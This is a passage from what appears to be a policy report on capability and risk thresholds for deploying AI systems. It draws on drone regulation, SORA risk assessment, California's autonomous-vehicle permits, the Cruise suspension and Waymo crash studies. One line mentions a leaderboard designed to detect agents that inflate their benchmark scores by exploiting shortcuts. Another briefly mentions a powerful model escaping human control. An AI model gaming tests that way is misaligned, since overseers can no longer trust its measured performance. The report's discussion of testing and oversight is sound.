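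The disagreement is partly about what the line is for. If the aim is to examine the newest models because nobody yet knows what they can do, it makes sense for the line to rise as models improve. But if the aim is to keep models with a known ability, such as breaking into control systems, out of a power station, the line should rise only if the station's defences improve, because a model is no safer when many others have the same ability.

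Compute thresholds also miss specialised models. ESM3, a biology model, used 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, but *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics fear companies will do this with California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

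Under a rule on where AI systems may operate, a regulator can at most use training compute to choose which systems to test against a capability ceiling. Compute can't serve as a capability floor, because no amount of it proves that a system can set a dose or steer a forklift.

### Testing the system as installed

The drafter also has to decide what testers should test, and may do so unintentionally by choosing one legal term over another. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) collects official definitions, including two from the European Commission. The Commission's 2025 description of a general-purpose AI model refers to training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video, while its 2018 description of AI-based systems includes robots, cars and drones. A rule about "models" could therefore lead to a test of the model alone, whereas a rule about "systems" can also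 cover the tools, memory and motors around it.

The difference matters because tools change what a model can do. A bare model looking for a fault in a program can only read the code. With a debugger, it can run the program, see where it fails and try again. Ansari argues that an agent's capability lies as much in its scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and memory) as in the model itself, but doesn't quantify this. The success of Google's bug-hunting system Big Sleep is consistent with that argument, but one success doesn't show how much the tools contributed. Adding other agents can have a similar effect. ExxonMobil's data-repair system, for example, was rated higher than the specialised agents within it.

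A regulator can require applicants to measure the gap. Testers would run the same model on the same tasks twice, once alone and once with the tools, memory and other agents it will have on the surface. They would allow the same number of attempts and the same amount of computing in both runs, since otherwise they might mistake the effect of extra thinking time for that of a tool. To estimate the system's maximum capability, they should include every tool it could reach from that surface, not only the ones the operator plans to use.

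Some of the software for such tests exists. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through nine benchmarks with common software. Its developers wanted to account for cost differences between agents with different scaffolding and to detect agents that raise their scores by exploiting shortcuts. The benchmarks cover web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service, so a hospital or warehouse would still need its own tests.

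How testers combine the results also matters. The Tool Dexterity Index, one measure in Lassiter and Bent's survey, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that makes the best choice nine times and misuses a tool once scores 0.8. That may be fine for a stock database, but if the tool is an infusion pump, the one misuse could kill someone. A floor for such a surface should limit dangerous errors separately, whatever the average score.

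### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by something a system can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the probability above which a given harm becomes unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues take examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

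AI law has nothing comparable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has specified what "acceptable risk" means in measurable terms.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The rule-maker decides how much risk is acceptable, traces how a capability could lead to harm, and then estimates the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.

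Suppose a hospital is setting a floor for a model that proposes pump doses, and it will accept no more than one serious overdose per 100,000 days of pump use. A pharmacist checks every dose and catches 90% of the dangerous ones, so the model may propose at most one dangerous dose per 10,000 days. If it proposes ten doses a day, no more than one in 100,000 can be dangerous. If the pharmacist is tired and catches only half, the limit tightens to one in 500,000. The same model could therefore be good enough for one ward but not for another where doses are checked less reliably.

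Koessler and colleagues argue that starting from risk lets regulators compare different dangers in the same units and makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They also criticise companies for setting capability thresholds based on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm while neglecting how likely that harm is, which can make the thresholds too strict.

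Their main reservation is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and would rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. This caution matters most for ceilings, because nobody has figures on how often a powerful model would escape human control, whereas a hospital can count doses and errors.

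### Leaving a margin

A test result is an estimate, so a system that scores exactly on the line may really be above or below it. If a system passes 90% of 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%, so the system has not been shown to meet a floor of 88%. The lower end of the interval should be above a floor, and the upper end should be below a ceiling.

The same problem affects records of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in *N* hours, it has to run for about 3*N* hours without failing. A limit of one failure in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours to verify, which a hundred robots could complete in less than two weeks of continuous work. The aviation standard would take about three billion hours. A record of operation can therefore support a floor against fairly common accidents, but not against very rare ones.

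A ceiling also needs a safety buffer for progress between reviews. Suppose a regulator reviews the line once a year and wants to catch every model with an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations today. To hold until the next review, the line would have to be set at 10²⁵ on Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, or at 2 × 10²⁴ at the top of Ho's range. More frequent reviews would allow a smaller buffer and catch fewer harmless models.

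### Retesting after updates

Updating a model can invalidate earlier capability test results, and the amount of compute an update uses is a poor guide to whether it has done so. California's compute threshold counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. But fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so it barely changes the total.

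Post-training can improve a model's ability far more than its share of the training cost suggests. In a rough illustration by Epoch AI, a developer spends $200 million on a model's initial training and $2 million on post-training. With newer reasoning techniques, the developer could spend the same $2 million on post-training and get equal performance with only $20 million of initial training. The saving depends on the test, but a rule that required a new assessment only after a large increase in compute would miss this kind of change.

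A better rule would list the changes that trigger a retest: new model weights, a new tool or permission, added memory, a larger run-time budget, or a move to another surface. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate works similarly. The hospital or warehouse may not know that its supplier has changed a model running on a remote server, so the supplier should also have to notify it and keep the old version available until the new one has passed the retest.

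After a minor update, testers could repeat only the tasks with the most serious consequences and a random sample of the rest, then run the full set if the results have changed. Scheduled retests would still be necessary, because the people, stock and networks around a system also change. A system's operating record should carry over to the new version only if the update doesn't change the parts that could cause the failure in question.

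### A general score and a particular surface

Even among tasks done entirely on a computer, the model with the highest overall score is not always the best choice. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on its general capabilities index, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A regulator who used the overall score to choose a system for repairing software would have picked the one that scored lower in software engineering.

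Performance in mathematics is even weaker evidence of how well a system can control a robot arm. In Sun and colleagues' burner experiment, leading models failed at a physical task even though they had the relevant knowledge. Skill at one physical task may not carry over to another either. Felicia and colleagues argue in a 2026 study, cited by Lassiter and Bent, that agents trained to work at a scale of centimetres, as in surgical stitching, fail at a scale of metres or kilometres.

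Even a test designed for moving machines can leave out what matters on a given surface. A common measure of navigation averages a robot's scores over all its trips. A trip scores zero if the robot misses its goal and *ℓ*/max(*p*, *ℓ*) if it succeeds, where *ℓ* is the length of the shortest route and *p* is the length of the route the robot took. A robot that always reaches its goal scores 1 if it always takes the shortest route and 0.5 if it always travels twice as far.

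The formula doesn't count collisions. A robot could score 1 after brushing past a worker on every trip, while one that took a longer route to keep its distance would score less. A minimum standard for warehouse robots would have to cover people stepping into the aisle, blocked routes and lost network connections, and give credit to a robot that stops when it should.

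## Limiting where a machine may move: drone rules

Drone law avoids many of these measurement problems because it seldom grades a drone by how well it flies. American and European regulators look mainly at how much harm the drone could do if it fell, who is underneath it, and how closely a person controls it. A 200-gram drone may therefore fly over passers-by even if its software is poor, while a 20-kilogram drone with excellent software may do so only if its maker or operator gets further approval.

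### Light drones within sight

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates most commercial drones under *Part 107* (2025), which covers those weighing less than 55 lb (25 kg) at take-off, including anything attached. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight without binoculars. The drone must give way to every other aircraft, stay below 100 mph and, except near tall structures, fly no higher than 400 ft (about 120 m). In controlled airspace, such as around large airports, the pilot needs permission from air traffic control.

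Part 107 also requires close human control. The pilot must pass a knowledge test, be able to direct the drone, and fly only one at a time. Someone without a certificate may take the controls only if a certified pilot can take over immediately. The pilot has the same duties when the drone steers itself, and must keep watching it however good its software is. An operator who wants to do more can apply for a waiver, but must show that the particular operation is safe.

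Flight over people who are not taking part in the operation depends on the drone's category:

| Category | What the drone must satisfy | Where it may fly over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs 0.55 lb (250 g) or less, with no exposed blades that would cut skin | Over people, but it may linger over crowds only if it meets remote identification rules |
| 2 | Would injure less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy; no such blades or safety defects | As Category 1 |
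| 3 | As Category 2, but with a limit of 25 foot-pounds | Never over open-air crowds; elsewhere only over a closed site whose occupants know about it, or without lingering |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | Within the limits the FAA sets for that aircraft |

The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) bases the first three categories on the risk of injury to people below. The FAA added the fourth after public comments, and it lets makers of heavier drones qualify with evidence that the aircraft is reliable. An inspector can check Category 1 mostly by weighing the drone. For Categories 2 and 3, the maker declares that the drone complies, using a test, analysis or inspection method that the FAA has accepted.

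### Energy carried and energy transferred

A moving object carries kinetic energy of ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 250 g drone flying at 19 m/s, the weight and speed limits of Europe's lightest class, carries ½ × 0.25 × 19², or about 45 joules. The American injury limits convert to about 15 and 34 joules. A drone light enough for Category 1, which has no injury test, can carry three times the energy specified in the Category 2 limit.

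The 45-joule figure measures the energy the drone carries, while the American limits apply to the energy transferred to the person it hits. A glancing blow transfers less than a direct hit, and a drone that bends or breaks absorbs some of the energy.

A simplified model shows how much stiffness matters. Suppose the drone hits a head of mass *M* = 4.5 kg squarely. At the moment of greatest compression, the energy deforming the two objects is ½*mv*² × *M*/(*m* + *M*), or about 43 joules. If both behave like springs, the head absorbs a share of *k*₁/(*k*₁ + *k*₂), where *k*₁ is the stiffness of the drone and *k*₂ that of the head. If the drone is a quarter as stiff as the head, the head absorbs about 9 joules. If the part that strikes is a battery casing ten times stiffer than the head, the head absorbs about 39 joules. The same drone at the same speed could therefore fall below both limits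 or exceed both.

Crash tests found a similar difference. In a 2017 study for the FAA, the university consortium ASSURE used crash-test dummies to compare a 2.7 lb quadcopter with blocks of wood and steel of the same weight. All three struck at roughly 50 feet per second, with at least 100 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. Using injury criteria from car safety, the researchers put the chance of a serious head injury at well below 1% for the drone and close to 100% for the wood and steel. The drone's estimated chance of causing a neck injury was higher, at 11–13%, so testing only for head injuries would have understated the risk.

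The FAA therefore wrote its limits in terms of injury. A maker may show that a drone carrying 60 foot-pounds of kinetic energy hurts a person no more than a rigid object that transfers 11. The FAA's rocket-launch rules already used 11 foot-pounds to decide which falling debris could seriously harm an unprotected person. For the blade rule, the FAA (2021) instead drew a comparison with the reasoning behind American standards for car windows, where regulators considered facial cuts because even relatively minor ones can disfigure.

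These limits address the injury a drone could cause by hitting a person, but not every harm a collision may lead to. A drone that would only bruise a pedestrian could still make a driver swerve, and Part 107 separately restricts flying over moving vehicles.

### Heavier drones beyond the pilot's sight

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could weigh up to 1,320 lb (600 kg) including their load and would fly from designated sites with controlled access, at or below 400 ft. At 19 m/s, a drone of that weight carries about 108,000 joules, more than 3,000 times the Category 3 figure. Softer materials can't make such an impact harmless, so the FAA has to keep these drones from crashing or keep them away from people.

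Under the proposal, operators of smaller fleets and lighter aircraft would need a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, and the operator would have to set up a training programme and a safety management system. Five population-density categories, from remote land to the centres of major cities, would determine how strict the precautions must be. Flights over large open-air gatherings would remain prohibited.

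Some of the permit limits allow heavier drones only where fewer people are below, regardless of how good the autopilot is. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists test flights with drones of up to 1,320 lb, but only over Category 1 land, which has the fewest people. Demonstration flights could use drones of up to 110 lb over land up to Category 2, and recreational flights could use drones of up to 55 lb over land up to Category 3.

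Part 108 would depend much more on the machine and the company that runs it than Part 107 does, which relies on a person watching one drone. An operations supervisor would answer for the whole operation and a flight coordinator would watch the flights and intervene if necessary, but neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention for safe flight. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) likewise describes automation as the main force changing aviation.

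Part 108 was not yet law in early December 2026. Ryan (2026) reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the White House's regulatory review office had been examining the final version since 10 July. The statutory deadline was 7 December. The FAA had missed an earlier date of 2 April, which DLA Piper calculated from an executive order. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need a waiver or exemption to fly drones out of sight.

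### How a drone avoids other aircraft

A drone that nobody is watching needs another way to detect nearby aircraft. Crewed aircraft in busy airspace generally have to broadcast their position through a system called ADS-B, and a drone can carry a receiver. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, most of which relied on these broadcasts.

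ADS-B has limited value because some aircraft do not transmit it. Gliders and balloons may have no electrical system to power a transmitter, some crop dusters and helicopters fly where the law does not require one, and police and military crews may have permission to switch theirs off. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft. They also said that someone could jam or falsify the GPS data it depends on. Drones generally may not transmit ADS-B, because large numbers of them could overload the frequency.

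Other sensors can detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and road traffic, and ground radar can have a short range and is hard to move. Extra equipment also makes the drone heavier and therefore more dangerous in a collision. Private pilots' groups nevertheless told GAO that ADS-B combined with a second sensor would be the safest choice at present. GAO interviewed about two dozen organisations, so these views do not represent the whole industry.

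GAO mainly criticized the FAA's planning. The FAA wants all aircraft eventually to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of the system working by about 2035. Its roadmap covers drone collision avoidance from 2024 to 2030 but sets no milestones after 2026. GAO recommended that the FAA assign responsibilities, estimate costs and set technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

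Part 108 would meanwhile change who gives way. Under the proposal, as the FAA restated it in January 2026, a drone would have right of way over a crewed aircraft except in four cases:

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position through ADS-B or an approved alternative;
- the encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, around busier airports;
- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
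- the encounter takes place over the most densely populated areas, Category 5.

A glider pilot without a transmitter would therefore often have to yield to a drone that is hard to see. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B for all operations below 500 ft, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, but instead proposed that aircraft not broadcasting their position lose priority over drones. The FAA had earlier told GAO that a similar recommendation from its advisory committee did not account for the limits on low-flying aircraft that don't broadcast, which might be unable to give way. AOPA (2025), which has an interest in the outcome because it represents private pilots, objects that the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of how many crewed aircraft fly at low altitude.

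The same uncertainty affects which sensors a drone must carry. Under the proposal, drones would have to detect silent aircraft only in Class B or C airspace or over Category 5 areas. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this confuses two risks. Population density indicates how many people a falling drone might hit, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. For example, a drone would not have to detect a crop duster working low over a field where hardly anyone lives. CSIS would require independent detection wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting a silent crewed aircraft.

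A drafter of rules for AI systems could easily repeat the mistake of treating a scale built for one danger as a general measure of risk and using it for another. Drone regulators need at least two maps, one of people and one of air traffic.

### The European categories

Two EU regulations from 2019 divide drone flights into three categories. In the open category, an operator needs no prior authorisation but must keep the drone within sight, below 120 m and away from crowds. The specific category covers riskier flights, which usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The certified category resembles ordinary aviation and includes carrying passengers, flying large drones over crowds and transporting especially dangerous goods.

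Drones sold for the open category carry class labels. The main limits are:

| Class | Main limits on the drone | Where it may fly in the open category |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Under 250 g and no faster than 19 m/s | May pass over uninvolved people |
| C1 | Under 900 g, or less than 80 joules transmitted to a head; no faster than 19 m/s | Near people, but the pilot must not plan to fly over uninvolved people |
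| C2 | Under 4 kg | Normally at least 30 m from uninvolved people, or 5 m in low-speed mode |
| C3 | Under 25 kg | Away from people, and 150 m from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas |
| C4 | Under 25 kg, with almost no automatic control | As C3 |

The 80-joule limit for C1 is more than twice the American Category 3 figure, but the two are hard to compare. The European limit applies to the energy transmitted to a person's head when the drone strikes at terminal velocity, whereas the American one compares the injury a drone causes with the injury from a rigid object. A drone can also qualify for C1 on weight alone. At 900 g and 19 m/s it carries about 162 joules, and its maker does not have to show how much of that would reach a person.

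European law treats autonomy separately from weight. It defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not allow such flights in the open category, so they need authorisation however good the autopilot is. If the pilot can take over, even a drone with a mediocre autopilot can sometimes follow a preprogrammed route without authorisation. Feng and colleagues propose a similar limit on autonomy for software agents.

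Class C4, intended largely for model aircraft, goes further by banning all automatic control except help with stability and a preset response to a lost signal. It is a rare example of a product class that excludes machines for being too capable. However, owners of the more automated C3 drones may fly them in the same places.

### One delivery flight, step by step

For the specific category, operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by an international group of aviation authorities. Suppose a company wants to carry medicines across a town from a pharmacy to a clinic. Its drone is 1.5 m wide, flies at up to 30 m/s and will travel out of sight at a height of 100 m in uncontrolled airspace. The company's assessment has ten steps under version 2.5.

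1. The company describes the flight: the drone, the route, the crew, the emergency procedures and the safety margins around the route.
2. It works out the initial ground risk from the drone's size, its speed and the population below. For a drone of this size over an area with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre, the score is 6.
3. It claims reductions. Most people along the route are indoors and the drone would not break through a roof, which takes off one point. A tested parachute that makes an impact much less dangerous takes off another, leaving 4.
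4. It finds the initial air risk, on a scale from a to d. Low flight over a town in uncontrolled airspace counts as c.
5. It may try to show that fewer aircraft use this airspace than the scale assumes, which could lower the class to b. The company has no traffic data, so the class stays at c.
6. It shows how the drone will avoid the aircraft that remain. For class c, the arrangements must remove roughly two-thirds of the remaining collision risk.
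7. It combines ground risk 4 with air risk c to obtain an assurance level of IV, on a scale from I to VI.
8. It checks what lies beyond the planned area. A stadium next to the route would call for stronger proof that the drone cannot stray.
9. It meets a list of safety objectives for design, maintenance, training and operation. The evidence must be stronger at higher assurance levels.
10. It assembles the evidence and submits it to the national aviation authority, which decides whether to authorise the flight.

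Location changes the result considerably. If the company flew the same drone and parachute over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, the ground risk would start at 4 and fall to 3, the air risk would be b, and the assurance level would drop to II. EASA normally examines the drone's design at level IV, but not usually at level II.

The rules therefore depend heavily on population figures, which EASA covers separately in its *Guidelines on static population density data* (2025). A static map can miss temporary crowds, since a field it marks as empty may hold a festival on the day of the flight.

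SORA's designers started from a target of about one death on the ground per million flight-hours and worked back to the reliability each operation needs. Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same approach for AI, but AI law does not yet take it. Level IV corresponds to about one loss of control in 10,000 flight-hours. Proving that rate from flight records alone would take too long for most new operations, so in practice much of the evidence has to come from the design.

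### What the classes leave out

Regulators can reasonably ignore the software on the lightest drones, because a machine too light and soft to do more than bruise someone remains so whichever program steers it. They could take the same approach to small indoor robots by limiting their mass, speed and grip force. It would not work for an email agent, because a message has no physical property that limits the harm it can do.

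A physical limit may still depend on software. Part 107 allows one drone to qualify for several categories in different modes, provided the pilot cannot switch between them by accident. If a drone qualifies for Category 2 only in a slow mode, the safety of the people below depends on the code that limits its speed. An update could raise that limit, and an inspector would not detect the change by weighing the drone.

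The light classes also consider only what happens when the drone hits someone. A 200 g drone could carry a vision system that maps a building and searches for an open window, and still be in the same class as a toy. Neither the American categories nor the European classes limit this kind of ability. They also don't loosen the rules for more capable drones, so two 3 kg drones in class C2 must keep the same distance from people even if only one can reliably avoid them.

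With heavier drones, the quality of the software helps determine whether a crash happens. Part 107 has no separate software test for Categories 1 to 3, although the ban on safety defects in Categories 2 and 3 could cover a known fault. Category 4 relies on airworthiness certification instead. Under the proposed Part 108, manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry standards that the FAA accepts, so those standards would largely determine the requirements for the autopilot. The proposal would also require traffic-data suppliers to keep records of software revisions, and manufacturers to keep records of each aircraft's configuration.

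SORA is more explicit. Where it requires strong containment, any software whose failure could directly send the drone outside its permitted area must follow a development standard that the authority recognises. Such standards work well for conventional code because engineers can trace each requirement to the lines that fulfil it and test them. A neural network trained to spot aircraft in camera images has no lines that correspond to each requirement, so the authority would need to know how often it mistakes a glider for a bird at different distances and in different light.

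## Widening permission as competence is shown: automated driving

Rules for automated driving depend much more than drone rules on how well the machine performs, because regulators can't make a two-tonne car harmless by limiting its weight or softening its bodywork. A company typically starts with a trained person behind the wheel, then removes that person, and then sells rides or cars to the public, and it has to supply evidence before each step.

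### What the SAE levels describe

Most of these rules rely on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects mistakes at once |
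| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | May stop watching, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing, and need not be in the car |
| 5 | As Level 4, wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

The most important legal boundary is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine.

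An SAE level describes how the maker divides the driving between person and system, not how well the system drives. A shuttle that circles a business park at 10 mph with nobody aboard is Level 4, even if it often brakes unnecessarily for harmless objects such as plastic bags. A system that can cross a city in rush hour without help is Level 2 if its maker designed it for a driver who must supervise throughout. It would still be Level 2 if engineers halved its error rate. The SAE levels are levels of autonomy, so a regulator needs separate evidence of how well a car drives.

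A level also doesn't specify where the car can drive, which is set separately by its operational design domain. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this domain as the conditions in which a system is specifically designed to function, including the weather, the time of day and the type of road. One domain might cover the mapped streets of central Phoenix in dry weather at up to 45 mph. If a Level 4 car meets thick fog there, it has left its domain, even though it is still on the mapped streets, and must reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop.

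The maker chooses the operating domain, so it can start on the roads where competence is easiest to show, but a good record there is weak evidence of competence on other roads.

### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rewrote its rules in April 2026. For cars and other light vehicles, the sequence is as follows.

| Permit | Who sits in the driving seat | Test miles on public roads beforehand |
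|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver, ready to take over immediately | None |
| Driverless testing | Nobody | 50,000 with a test driver |
| Deployment | Nobody at Levels 4 and 5; at Level 3, a person ready to take over | A further 50,000 without a driver at Levels 4 and 5; 50,000 with one at Level 3 |

For the first permit, the company must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. Before it uses public roads, it must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that imitate each domain as closely as practicable. It lists every vehicle and its software version, and submits a safety case to show that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. Members of the public may ride along, but the company can't charge them.

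To remove the driver, the company certifies that the system is Level 4 or 5 and lists the conditions it can't handle. The company reports its miles, collisions, hard braking and system failures. It also needs a communication link to remote staff and a plan with instructions for police and firefighters on how to stop, enter and move the car. Rides are still free at this stage.

For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the maker to certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside their domain. Drafters in other fields could copy this condition, which builds the declared limit into the vehicle's design. A company that wants to run robotaxis needs separate approval from the state's utilities commission. The law blog Inside Global Tech notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged.

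In California, permission covers only the operating domain described in the application. A company testing without a driver must apply again to add a type of road, a new area or different hours, or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. Before applying again, it needs at least 25,000 miles of testing with a driver. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would lapse after similar changes. However, California's list of changes that require a new application for driverless testing doesn't include a new version of the driving software, which could alter the car's behaviour on every road at once.

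Heavy trucks, which California excluded until this year, need ten times the mileage at each stage. The law firm Covington (2026) puts the total at a million miles, 200,000 of which must be in California. Trucks must also stay off most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Some vehicles, including motorcycles, household moving trucks and tankers carrying bulk liquids, remain excluded however well they drive.

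### How much 50,000 miles can prove

American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. A system that crashed 30 times as often would have a 5% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. Driving that far can reveal a bad system and give engineers experience of the domain, but it can't show that a car is as safe as an average driver.

California's rules don't set a maximum crash rate. The DMV can refuse or revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk", but Covington points out that the rules don't define the term. The rules are more exact about the human test driver, who may have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured anyone and no drink-driving conviction in the past ten years.

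The DMV therefore relies mostly on the safety case to judge whether a car is safe. An official reading it can ask whether the company tested the car with children stepping out between parked vans, which a mileage total wouldn't show. But the company writes the argument and chooses much of the evidence, so the result depends on how expert and sceptical the official is. The DMV may consult outside experts but isn't required to.

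### Taking permission away: Cruise in 2023

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request.

On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safe thing for a Level 4 car to do after a collision, and the software hadn't recognised that someone was underneath.

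The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It found that the vehicles weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video, at times over a poor internet connection, but hadn't told officials about the dragging.

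The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a driver, which returned the company to an earlier stage of permission without banning it. Two days after the DMV's decision, Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, and it never resumed its robotaxi service. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Cruise had passed through every stage of the permit system, and the failure involved an event so rare that any realistic amount of test driving would probably have missed it. The regulator's response also depended on evidence that the company held. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can require footage and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but the crucial footage here showed what happened afterward. Failure to answer a request for information is itself a ground for suspension.

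Under the new rules, the DMV can also penalize a company without suspending it, by cutting its fleet, hours or area, or by requiring a test driver in the car again. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before a suspension or revocation, but must act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Emergency officials can temporarily close an area by sending the company an electronic message, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

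### The crash record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has by far the longest public record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. The researchers estimated human drivers' crash rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, then compared Waymo's rates with them for 11 types of crash.

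The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87–99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, as were single-vehicle crashes. No type of crash was significantly more common. The breakdown matters because a car that rarely hits other vehicles could have a low overall crash rate even if it often hits cyclists.

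An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar conclusion. It compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the sort people usually report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to CBT News' *Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less than humans, IIHS study finds*.

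Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers varied by city. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* lists crash rates 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, though the sample was small. A regulator in another city therefore couldn't assume that the average would apply there.

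The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two further limits. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the study period, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo has since opened freeway rides to the public, so the results don't cover all the roads its cars now use. The cars also often travel empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt.

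Deaths are even harder to compare. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. At the American average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes rural roads and freeways, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so one or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

Even so, this is much better evidence of competence than regulators have for most AI systems. It covers one company's cars in particular cities, and almost all of it came after California let the company remove the driver.

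### The UN and British rules

The human average in these studies includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British law sets a higher standard. UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise, and the principles must aim to ensure that those vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The law firm CMS counts ten principles in the draft, and the consultation on it closed in September 2026.

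The Act doesn't use the SAE levels. It treats a vehicle as driving itself if the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention", as quoted by Shakespeare Martineau, another law firm. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who is in a position to take control but isn't driving.

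Most of this system is not yet in operation. Jones Day (2026) expects the Act to come fully into force from late 2027. Meanwhile, a pilot scheme allows vehicles on British public roads without a safety driver for the first time (Gardner, 2026). The government is using the pilot to gather evidence for the permanent rules.

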